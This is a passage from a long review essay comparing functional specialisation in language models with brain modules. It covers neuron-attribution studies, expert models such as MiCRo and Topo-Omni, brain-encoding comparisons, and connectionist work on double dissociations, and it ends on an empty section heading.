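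The localizer's small size may be part of the problem. With ten stories in each condition, the unit from the earlier example (a difference of 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.5) would have an expected t-value of only 1.3. Among 131,072 units with no real preference, about 1,300 would score above 2.55 by chance. The top 1% could therefore be mostly noise. Ten stories are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a person, but a scanner averages over many neurons in each cube of tissue.

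The damage from the lowest-ranked units is less strange than Jamaa and colleagues suggest, if "lowest" means the most negative values. Activations in a residual stream can be negative, so a value of −8 represents strong activity. The units indifferent to the contrast are those with differences closest to zero.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, replaced the localizer with a method that selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The 46 tasks covered four domains, each corresponding to a brain network:

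- Language had 8 tasks, such as choosing "are" after "the keys".
- Formal reasoning had 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code, which engage the multiple-demand network in people.
- Physical reasoning had 9 tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks. Neuroscientists have described a separate network for judgements like these.
- Social reasoning had 9 tasks, such as what a person feels after losing a competition.

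The researchers acknowledge that some of these assignments are informed guesses, because many of the individual tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 65 + 16 and 86 + 16. For each neuron $i$ in the feed-forward layers, the researchers calculated

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

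Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on each version, and $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ is how fast the preference for the correct answer changes with that activity. If a neuron has activity 3 after "the keys" and 1 after "the key", and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its score is 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two versions and affects the answer. In an MoE, changes in routing could make these gradient estimates unreliable, a problem dense models don't have.

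For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between every pair of tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that wasn't told the domains sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap. The clusters matched the domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

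For sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is still far more than the 0.1% expected for two random sets. Most of the neurons differ even between tasks in the same domain.

The 0.1% cutoff also matters. With the top 5% of neurons, tasks share about 25% within a domain and 19% across domains. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of this size would share only 5%. The neurons with the strongest effects are fairly specific to a domain, while many kinds of task use a much larger group of neurons with weaker effects.

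### Swapping activity and removing neurons

To test the estimates, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and intervened on them while the model performed another. This separates selection from testing more strictly than using different examples of the same task. They intervened by activation patching, which replaced each neuron's value with its value from the alternative version of the problem, rather than with zero.

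They also repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons set to zero. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons chosen from | Swapped, same domain | Swapped, other domains | Zeroed, same domain | Zeroed, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
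| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The figures for swapping are averages over all six models. Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, because each set of neurons affects other tasks in its own domain far more than tasks in other domains. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker. The effect of swapping was not statistically significant, and zeroing the social reasoning neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by only 1.5 points.

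The paper's headline figures are an average drop of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs, so it dominates the within-domain average. Weighting the four domains equally lowers that average to 19.1%.

Swapping neurons' values between two problems tests less than removing the neurons would, because it only tests the effect of differences between the problems. Suppose the model has to decide whether a rubber duck floats, and the alternative problem is about an iron chain. A neuron that represents whether a noun is singular has much the same value in both, so the swap barely changes it. The answer could depend on that value, and the experiment wouldn't detect it. The language neurons' tiny effect on other domains therefore shows that they don't carry the information that separates the two physics problems, but the model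 may still need them to do physics.

Zeroing does test that, and language neurons still passed. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in their own domain and 0.7 points elsewhere. So the separation in Qwen2.5-32B doesn't depend on swapping, though swapping accounts for most of its size. The separation is less clear with larger sets of neurons. Swapping the top 5% of neurons in the same model lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

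Han and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups removed different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed language units in the residual stream, which every later layer reads, and their models lost every ability. Han and colleagues removed feed-forward neurons, which they chose by their effect at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Those neurons help select the right word form. Neurons that help the model process the earlier words may not have scored highly at that position, so a model could lose the chosen neurons and still understand the question.

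Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model's answer had the physics right but contained grammatical mistakes. When they zeroed the top physical-reasoning neurons, the answer was grammatical but its conclusions were wrong. In this one example, comprehension survived the loss of those language neurons.

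### Reasoning or shared formats

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary and formats, so they could use the same neurons even if the reasoning differed. As a check, Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a much smaller model that solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. It scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually chose the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning.

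This shows that the method doesn't find four domains in every model, but it can't show why the larger models have them. A model that doesn't use the difference between two problems has no neurons that turn that difference into the right answer, whatever the format.

The researchers also used four measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping tasks by the best of these measures recovered the domains much less well than grouping them by neuron overlap, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still had higher neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning, but the coefficient for sharing a domain was 0.14 with the best measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the cruder ones. The meaning of the prompts therefore probably explains a good part of the pattern.

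None of these controls accounts for the tasks' answers. The method scores neurons by how much they favour one answer over another, so a neuron that promotes numbers will score highly on any task with a numerical answer. All nine arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks have numerical answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and one question. Giving tasks from different domains the same template and the same possible answers would show how much of the separation comes from reasoning.

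Han and colleagues don't define modularity formally, but they use it to mean that tasks in the same domain share more neurons, and affect each other more when those neurons change, than tasks in different domains. This is closest to networks with preferred functions. It doesn't require all tasks in a domain to share one set of neurons. They also don't test encapsulation, so their claim doesn't conflict with Fodor's view that reasoning isn't modular in his sense.

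The results suggest a different way to group tasks in tests of experts. When Salomone and colleagues masked experts for code in Command A+, performance on mathematics fell too, which was evidence against code being a separate module. But if code and mathematics belong to one domain, as they do in the multiple-demand network, that damage is expected, and the right test is whether experts for both can be removed without harming language or social reasoning. A study of dense models can't show whether an MoE places the neurons for one domain in the same experts.

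### When two abilities share units

People often have to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. This pragmatic reasoning draws on the brain's theory-of-mind network as well as its language network. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models also use the same units for pragmatic reasoning and theory of mind.

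Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind correlated with accuracy on pragmatics at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. But the correlation could come from something else that good models share, so the researchers also intervened on 20 dense models from four families.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 new items for every condition of four localizers, 1,400 in total, to make up for the shortage of examples. The localizers covered false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral judgements. In each model, the researchers zeroed up to 1% of the units, choosing those that best distinguished the theory-of-mind stories from the control stories. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that showed almost no difference between the two kinds of story, which avoids the problem of strongly negative units.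 They tested the models on public benchmarks that were separate from the stories used to select the units.

Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25 and on pragmatics by 0.30, in the units of the study's statistical model. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the control units, which therefore caused about three quarters as much damage. If the figures are log-odds, as is usual for this type of statistical model, 0.06 is a difference of about 1.5 percentage points for a language model that starts at 60% accuracy.

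One of the six predictions failed. If the units serve social reasoning, removing them should hurt pragmatics more than basic language ability. The estimated damage was greater for pragmatics, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out equal damage. Removing the units also impaired entity tracking (remembering where things are and what has happened to them) about as much as it impaired the social tasks. False-belief stories usually involve an object that someone moves, so the shared units may track objects and people without representing what anyone believes.

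Removing the units found by the localizer for communicative intentions, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, did no more damage than removing the control units. The overall effect came mainly from the localizers for false beliefs and economic games. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. They chose units using theory of mind and tested both theory of mind and pragmatics, but they didn't choose units using pragmatics and test theory of mind. Losing something more basic can also damage both abilities. To rule this out, they would need to show that the model still performs well on a difficult non-social task after the units are removed.

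### Why training might separate some abilities

Vision research offers a simpler case with only two tasks. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks, an older type of image model without experts, to recognise faces, other objects or both. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, networks trained on faces did worse at categorising objects than networks trained on objects, and vice versa. The two tasks therefore seem to benefit from different features.

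A network trained to recognise both faces and objects did well at both tasks by separating them. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, its early stages served both tasks, while its late stages had parts dedicated to faces, a division nobody had built in. An abstract of a talk about the work, on the site World Wide, reports less separation when the researchers combined object recognition with recognising food or cars, for which the brain apparently has no specialised regions.

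One traditional explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons inactive during any one task reduces that use. Han and colleagues point out that a language model's training objective doesn't penalise active neurons, so if models specialise anyway, saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. They suggest that separate neurons prevent interference, both when a model does several kinds of reasoning at once and when learning one task would otherwise disrupt another.

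The face experiments fit this explanation, because the tasks that separated were ones for which a single set of features worked poorly. But they don't test it directly, and Han and colleagues did not measure interference. One way to measure it would be to train models in which some neurons have to serve two domains, and check whether learning one domain then does more damage to the other.

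## Models built with brain-like modules and compared with brain recordings

Han and colleagues looked for a brain-like division in models not designed to have one. Other researchers build the division in by assigning experts to particular brain networks, giving a model's units spatial positions like those of neurons in the cortex, or specialising separate copies of a model in different kinds of content. Some also compare the resulting models with recordings of brain activity.

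This work can show that training produces a specialised part, that the part is necessary for the model to do the matching task, or that the part's activations predict activity in the matching brain region. None of these results implies the others. For example, an arithmetic expert could be necessary for doing sums and still predict the brain's response to arithmetic no better than a grammar expert does.

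### Experts for four brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) presents MiCRo, a model with four experts in every layer. The language, logic and social experts correspond to the brain's language, multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks, respectively. The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active at rest and when people remember or imagine things.

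The researchers started from small dense models, copied each layer four times and added routers that send each token to one copy. Each copy has its own attention as well as its own feed-forward network, whereas the experts in an ordinary MoE layer share attention. Training then had three stages:

1. The researchers took 3,055 examples from 19 reasoning datasets, with worked solutions mostly written by OpenAI's o1 model. GPT-4o assigned each phrase of each solution to one of the four experts, and these labels decided which expert processed which tokens while the experts trained.
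2. They froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, without labels or any other pressure to keep the experts apart.

Routing hardly changed during the third stage, so a small amount of labelled text was enough to create a lasting division between the experts. On new questions about each domain, tokens mostly went to the intended expert. The language expert was most active in the early layers and the others were more active later, although the training didn't require this. However, GPT-5 wrote the new questions from the same descriptions of brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training text. Human ratings of 1,000 six-word sentences provide a more independent check. The router tended to give the social expert more probability when people rated a sentence as more about someone's mental state, with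 a correlation of 0.7.

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised it, so the loss does not come from removing just any expert. Removing the language expert reduced performance on almost everything, as zeroing the language units of dense models did. None of the benchmarks was mainly about social reasoning, so the evidence that the social expert matters comes largely from examples of steering. When the researchers switched off the social expert, MiCRo's replies to personal problems became more analytical and less sympathetic.

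Localizers gave mixed results. The multiple-demand network localizer mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language localizer picked out more units in the language expert in early layers, but more in the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localizer, which used ten pairs of stories, didn't isolate the social expert well.

In the version published at the ICLR conference, AlKhamissi and colleagues write that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable baselines. These are the accuracies for the two Llama models, in per cent. "Unassigned" is the same four-way design trained on the same data but without assigned domains:

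| Starting model | Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| | unassigned | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | unassigned | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

MiCRo usually beat the version without assigned domains. But when four further benchmarks are included, the dense model scored higher than MiCRo in 14 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than the sampling error. MiCRo also stores four copies of every layer. Assigning domains seems to recover much of the accuracy lost by splitting the model. The researchers also report higher scores for MiCRo with an expert removed, but on MMLU and BBH they used those same scores to choose which expert to remove, which can only raise the result.

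The method was unreliable with ordinary MoE layers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama version specialised as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 versions did not. Two smaller SmolLM2 versions specialised only partly. It is therefore unclear whether this training could give the experts in current large MoE models brain-like roles.

### Making long connections costly

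In the brain, long connections take up space and use energy, so keeping neurons that communicate close together saves both. Training an ordinary artificial network doesn't favor any such arrangement, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the output nor the training objective.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, added this pressure with a method called Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They gave every neuron a position and trained the network to minimise

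$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,(\ell^w + \ell^b), \qquad \ell^w = \sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error, $w_{ijk}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ijk}$ is the distance between them, and $\ell^b$ is a similar penalty on the biases. A weight of 0.5 costs 1 over a distance of 2, but only 0.25 over a distance of 0.5. During training, the method also swaps neurons within a layer whenever this shortens the connections.

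In small networks the resulting modules were visible in a drawing of the weights. A network that computed two unrelated formulas split into two separate halves. In the journal version, Liu and his co-authors also measured modularity numerically, and this method scored highest on every test problem. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, for example from 98.5% to 98.0% in recognising handwritten digits, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold. *Growing Brains* applied the method to recurrent networks and found that neurons with similar functions also ended up close together.

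A module that is visible in a network's wiring doesn't necessarily have its own function, however. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three separate parts, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network reaches its answer by a vote among the three parts.

### A model arranged on a sheet

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues applied a related idea to a much larger model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (June 2026). Their model, Topo-Omni, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes video, sound and text. After each layer, a trained projection maps the activations onto a grid of units, and its inverse maps them back. They joined the grids into one sheet, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them.

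For each pair of nearby units, they computed the correlation $r_{ij}$ between the units' activity across videos and the proximity $d_{ij} = 1/(1 + \text{distance})$. The spatial part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(\{r_{ij}\}, \{d_{ij}\})\right)$$

Two units one step apart have a proximity of 0.5, and two units four steps apart have a proximity of 0.2. The loss falls when closer pairs behave more alike. The researchers treat similarity between neighbours as a stand-in for short wiring, although the loss doesn't measure connections. A second term kept the model's video captions close to those of the original Qwen model.

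They then gave Topo-Omni localizer stimuli that neuroscientists had used with six people. The table shows how selective the chosen units were, as the difference between their average responses to the preferred condition and to the others, in standard deviations. For the visual regions, it also shows how closely the units' responses to ten kinds of stimulus matched those of the human region:

| Contrast | Selectivity | Correlation with human region |
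|---|---|---|
| Faces vs objects | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Objects vs words | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Scenes vs objects | 0.21 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Words vs objects | 0.19 | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Sentences vs non-words | 1.39 | not given |
| Arithmetic vs story questions | 0.54 | not given |
| False beliefs vs false photographs | 0.15 | not given |

A version trained without the spatial loss matched the human regions about equally well, so the loss doesn't explain the matching responses. It changes where the selective units are. The researchers also set part of the layout by giving vision and hearing separate areas and searching for the visual regions only in the vision area. Without that restriction, units selective for the visual categories also appeared in the language area.

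The interventions show that the face units affect the model's answers. When the researchers pushed 15% of them towards their usual response to faces, Topo-Omni identified a face in almost every stimulus. Pushing the most selective 10% the opposite way reduced face identification almost to zero and left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. However, this suppression pushes activity away from the face response instead of just removing it, so it might bias the model against answering "face" as well as remove information about faces. Zeroing the units or setting them to their average activity would separate these effects.

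### Predicting brain activity from a model

To compare a model with a brain, researchers usually build an encoding model. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. People in the scanner read, listen to or watch the same material that the model processes. The comparison has four steps:

1. Divide the material into a training part and a test part.
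2. On the training part, fit a regression that predicts the voxel responses $y(x)$ to each item $x$ from the model's activations $z(x)$.
3. Predict the responses to the test part and compute their correlation with the measured ones.
4. Compare that correlation with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

A model has so many activations that an ordinary regression could fit noise, so researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

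$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_{x} \lVert y(x) - Wz(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Researchers can estimate the noise ceiling by showing people the same item several times. If a voxel's average responses in two halves of the repeats correlate at $r = 0.47$, the reliability of the average over all repeats is $2r/(1+r) = 0.64$, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.8. A model that predicts the voxel with a correlation of 0.4 reaches half of the ceiling.

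The Topo-Omni researchers used recordings from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs. They predicted responses in face regions from the model's most face-selective units, and did the same for scenes, bodies and written words. In one well-known face region, the corrected correlation was 0.742 for Topo-Omni, 0.740 for the version without the spatial loss and 0.738 for the original Qwen model. In each of twelve regions, the three models' scores differed by at most about 0.005. This supports the researchers' claim that the layout doesn't harm predictions. But they don't report how well the scene units, for example, predict the face regions, so the scores don't show that each group of units predicts its own region better than the other groups do.

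The researchers also used Topo-Omni to look for brain regions that neuroscientists hadn't described. They grouped film clips by content, picked out groups that drove particular units in the model, and checked brain recordings of 83 people watching the clips. Clips of animals and of natural landscapes each produced clusters of activity in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers acknowledge that this finding comes from one dataset and that nobody has tested whether these areas are needed for processing animals or landscapes.

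### Specialising whole models

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, directly tested the match between domain and brain region. They made six specialised versions of a dense model, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They call these versions experts, but each is a whole model. They made some by instructing the model to focus on its domain and others by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. They used three starting models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

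The recordings came from 3 people listening to stories, 49 listening to *The Little Prince* and 10 reading separate sentences. For the two story datasets, the researchers defined each domain's brain region from a database of published scans. In each region, they ranked the six models by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it, relative to the average of the six. Their score, called displacement, is the rank expected by chance (3.5) minus the average rank of the matching models. If the matching models ranked 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 4 in their regions, their average rank would be 2.17 and the displacement would be 1.33.

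Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of starting model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The largest value, 1.56, came from the dataset with only three people. When the researchers pooled all 62 people, displacement ranged from 0.17 to 0.49.

For each combination, they chose the layer that gave the best result, and for fine-tuning they also chose the best size for the added weights. They recognise that this selection inflates the scores. The average displacement was 0.55, but models with randomly shuffled domain labels reached 0.31 after the same selection. The difference was still significant, and without selection 66 of 90 results were positive. So the effect is probably real, but more than half of the 0.55 average could come from choosing the settings.

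The improvement in prediction is also tiny. In the pooled data, the matching model's correlation inside its region was only 0.0006 to 0.0014 higher than the other models' average. Sourati and colleagues say this is because the six versions are nearly the same model, with maps of prediction accuracy that typically correlate at about 0.98. Accuracy over the whole brain hardly changed. For LLaMA in the 49-person dataset, it rose by 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with fine-tuning, but neither change was significant.

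The study's main strength is its controls. They made five other sets of models by adding random weights, training on a mixture of all six domains, giving instructions about irrelevant fields such as typewriter restoration, training on altered spelling and style, or supplying lists of domain words without an instruction. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the specialised models scored above the 95th percentile of the scores that the mixture-trained models could reach when paired arbitrarily with the regions. Training on altered spelling and style changed predictions nearly four times as much as specialisation did, but not in a pattern that matched the regions. The word lists were a harder test, though the specialised models still beat them in seven of nine comparisons. For Qwen on both story datasets, the models given only word lists did at least as well as the specialised ones.

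Specialised behaviour also did not guarantee a match with the brain. Fine-tuning made the spatial model better at predicting spatial text, but on average it ranked at chance in the spatial region. A spatial instruction without fine-tuning did produce a match.

The studies therefore support different claims:

| Study | Did specialised parts form? | Does the task need them? | Do they predict the matching region best? |
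|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Inspired Modular Training | yes, in small networks | yes, but some parts share one job | not tested |
| MiCRo | yes, with labelled examples | yes for logic; less clear for social reasoning | not tested |
| Topo-Omni | yes, but selective units also form without the spatial loss | yes for faces | no comparison between groups of units |
| Specialised language models | yes, as whole models | not tested | slightly more often than chance |

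### Why good predictions don't show the same computation

A regression can use any information that is linearly available in the activations, however the model obtained it. Suppose a brain region responds in proportion to the number of people in a story. One model might track each character, while another estimates the number from how many names it has read. If both estimates are accurate, both models predict the region well. A model with one unit for the number of men and another for the number of women would also work, because the regression can add them.

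In the Topo-Omni comparison, one model has similar units grouped together on a sheet and the other doesn't, yet their brain scores are almost identical. The scores therefore can't show whether the brain's spatial organisation matters for what it computes. The researchers say their sheet represents organising principles, not detailed anatomy. They add that development, the statistics of experience and other pressures probably shape the cortex too, and that their model can't separate these influences.

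Sourati and colleagues address the flexibility of regression more directly, arguing that specialisation can change a model's representations in ways that reweighting a general model's activations can't reproduce. Their comparison partly supports this, because they fit a separate, equally flexible regression to each version, so any consistent difference between versions must come from the activations. But that difference may only mean that some information is easier to read out from one version's activations than from another's. They don't test whether the social model and the brain's social network use the same steps to work out what someone believes.

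They also cite a theory that systems trained on sufficiently hard, human-like tasks tend to develop similar internal representations. If the theory is right, accurate predictions of brain activity would be better evidence that a model and the brain represent things similarly. But a model can predict brain activity well for other reasons, so accurate predictions alone can't establish the theory.

MiCRo's designers haven't yet made the comparison. They say that the tasks used in existing recordings rarely engage networks outside language, and that many recordings group similar items into blocks, so researchers can't analyse the response to each item. Better recordings would show whether the logic expert predicts activity in the multiple-demand network better than the social expert does. To learn whether the logic expert and that network also work alike, researchers would have to disturb both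 and compare the errors. The Topo-Omni researchers propose using their model to choose targets for magnetic stimulation of the human brain, which would make such a comparison possible.

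## How far the comparison with the brain holds

The strongest case for comparing language models with brains is that both divide at least some of their work among specialised parts, whether or not experts and brain regions are built alike. Dense models develop this division without anyone designing it. Researchers can study both systems by finding out what a part responds to and what fails without it. Models also allow experiments that brains don't, such as recording every unit, removing a part and putting it back, copying activity from one run into another, and retraining the same network with one condition changed. If two systems with such different histories divide the same tasks in the same way, the tasks themselves probably explain why, and findings about one system suggest what to look for in the other.

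This argument supports conclusions about function better than those about mechanism. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, and both focus light through a lens onto a sheet of receptors, which suggests that using a lens is a good way to see. But an octopus's receptors face the light and ours face away from it, so the wiring of one eye is a poor guide to the wiring of the other.

### Where the boundaries come from

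Engineers set the boundaries between experts before training by choosing how many experts a layer contains and how large they are. Training changes only what the experts compute and which tokens they receive. For each token, the router leaves most experts completely off, and load balancing pushes the model to use all of them about equally. The brain doesn't turn regions completely off in this way, and no known rule makes it use them equally. Individual neurons do adjust themselves to keep their average activity in a normal range (homeostatic plasticity), but this doesn't balance activity across regions.

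Long connections in the brain also take up space and use energy. Neuroscientists had long suspected that pressure to save both produces modules as a side effect, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* by simulating evolution.

Their networks received eight inputs, like a retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Each network had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. The researchers started with random networks, made randomly mutated copies of the better ones, and repeated this for 25,000 generations. In one condition, only performance affected which networks were copied. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though length counted only a quarter of the time.

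To measure modularity, they divided each network into the groups that gave the highest value of

$$Q = \text{share of connections within groups} - \text{share expected at random}$$

Suppose a network has two equal groups, and 80% of its connections lie within them. In a comparable random network about half would, so $Q$ is 0.3. These are the results from 50 trials of each condition:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
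|---|---|---|
| Modularity, $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers took networks that already performed perfectly and changed the question. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted much faster, probably because the new question combined the same two sub-answers differently.

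The task had separable parts in both conditions, but networks selected for performance alone never separated the left inputs from the right ones. Clune and colleagues explain that many networks without modules also solve the task perfectly, so selection for performance alone doesn't favor modules. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, are modular. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules hierarchically. Without that cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

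Penalizing connections made networks more modular even on a task with no separable parts, in which the network needed every input to decide whether any four pixels were on. So a network can have separate groups of connections that don't correspond to separate jobs. Neither field can assume that a structural boundary separates functions, because a boundary in the brain's anatomy may reflect pressure to limit wiring, and a boundary between experts reflects an engineer's choice.

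These networks were very small, and the researchers present wiring cost as one of several possible causes. Environments that keep recombining the same subproblems also produced modules, and the two pressures together produced more than either alone. There is good evidence that nervous systems keep their wiring short, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's modularity results from short wiring.

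Ordinary training has no wiring cost. Large MoE models spread their experts over many machines, and sending tokens between machines takes time, but the usual training loss ignores that. Wiring cost therefore can't explain the groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found in dense models. A defender of the comparison can reasonably argue that agreement between systems under different pressures is more informative about function, since it points to something the tasks themselves require. But a defender who argues this concedes that the same process didn't produce the divisions in both systems.

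### Opposite impairments in one network

Much of the evidence for modules in people comes from double dissociations, but a network can produce one without having a module for either ability. Plaut demonstrated this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) with a network that reads words through their meanings. He and Tim Shallice had built it to simulate deep dyslexia (*Deep Dyslexia*, 1993). People with this disorder make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, though one patient, CAV, read abstract words better.

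In the network, letter units send signals through an intermediate layer to semantic units, each of which stands for a feature of a word's meaning. The semantic units also exchange signals with "clean-up" units, which pull a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Concrete words have more semantic features than abstract words, so the clean-up units have more features to use when correcting the pattern. The network therefore comes to rely more on clean-up for concrete words and more on the signals from the letters for abstract words.

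Damage to the connections from the letter units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired performance on concrete ones. Both sets of connections process every word, although the traditional interpretation of this pattern would be one module for each kind of word. When Plaut removed connections at random, individual lesions in either place sometimes produced either impairment, so two patients with opposite problems could have injuries in the same place.

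Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test in a simpler network. The network had only connections from letters to meanings and among the semantic units, with no intermediate layer or clean-up units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and treated the 100 copies as patients. In each copy they removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. They then measured the distance between each word's correct meaning and the network's output.

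Damage to the letter connections usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the connections among semantic units impaired concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. The simpler network thus replicated Plaut's finding for only one of the two sets of connections.

The distance measure may account for part of the second result. It is the square root of the summed squared errors over all features. If damage silenced the semantic units completely, a concrete word with 16 features would be $\sqrt{16} = 4$ away from its correct meaning, and an abstract word with 4 features only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ away. A total loss of meaning would therefore count as an impairment for concrete words. This bias can't explain the impairments for abstract words, which go in the opposite direction. Malharin and colleagues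 also set no minimum size for an impairment, so the reversed cases include networks in which the two kinds of word differed very little.

Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that patients with the reverse of the usual deficit are just the tail of a bell curve. Suppose that random lesions of one kind lower abstract reading by an average of 5 points more than concrete reading, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. About 16 patients in 100 would then lose more concrete than abstract reading, and about two of those 16 would lose at least 5 points more. A researcher who published one of those two alongside a typical patient would have a double dissociation from a single kind of damage.

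Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), defends a more limited use of the method. He excludes very small networks, in which a single neuron can act as a module, and cases in which two tasks draw on one resource in different ways. Suppose light damage leaves one patient with scores of 70 on task 1 and 90 on task 2, and heavy damage leaves another with 40 and 20. The first patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the second does the reverse, but the second scores lower than the first on both tasks. Stronger evidence requires each patient to outscore the other on one of the tasks.

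With these exclusions, Bullinaria argues, a network whose processing is distributed across all its units produces only single dissociations, provided the researcher controls for how often each word occurs. Without that control, he says, a true double dissociation can arise between common irregular words and rare regular ones. He considers Plaut's result "more a different use of terminology than a different conclusion". The dispute is partly about terminology, because the two sets of connections in Plaut's network contribute differently. The double dissociation correctly indicates some specialisation, but it suggests that one set is for concrete words and the other for abstract words, when neither set is specific to either kind.

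The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations can't, in general, reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Model researchers have an advantage because they can make thousands of equally severe lesions and report the whole distribution of effects. The ten or so random groups in the Command A+ test were too few to show how often a random group would look like a module.

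### Removing transistors from a chip

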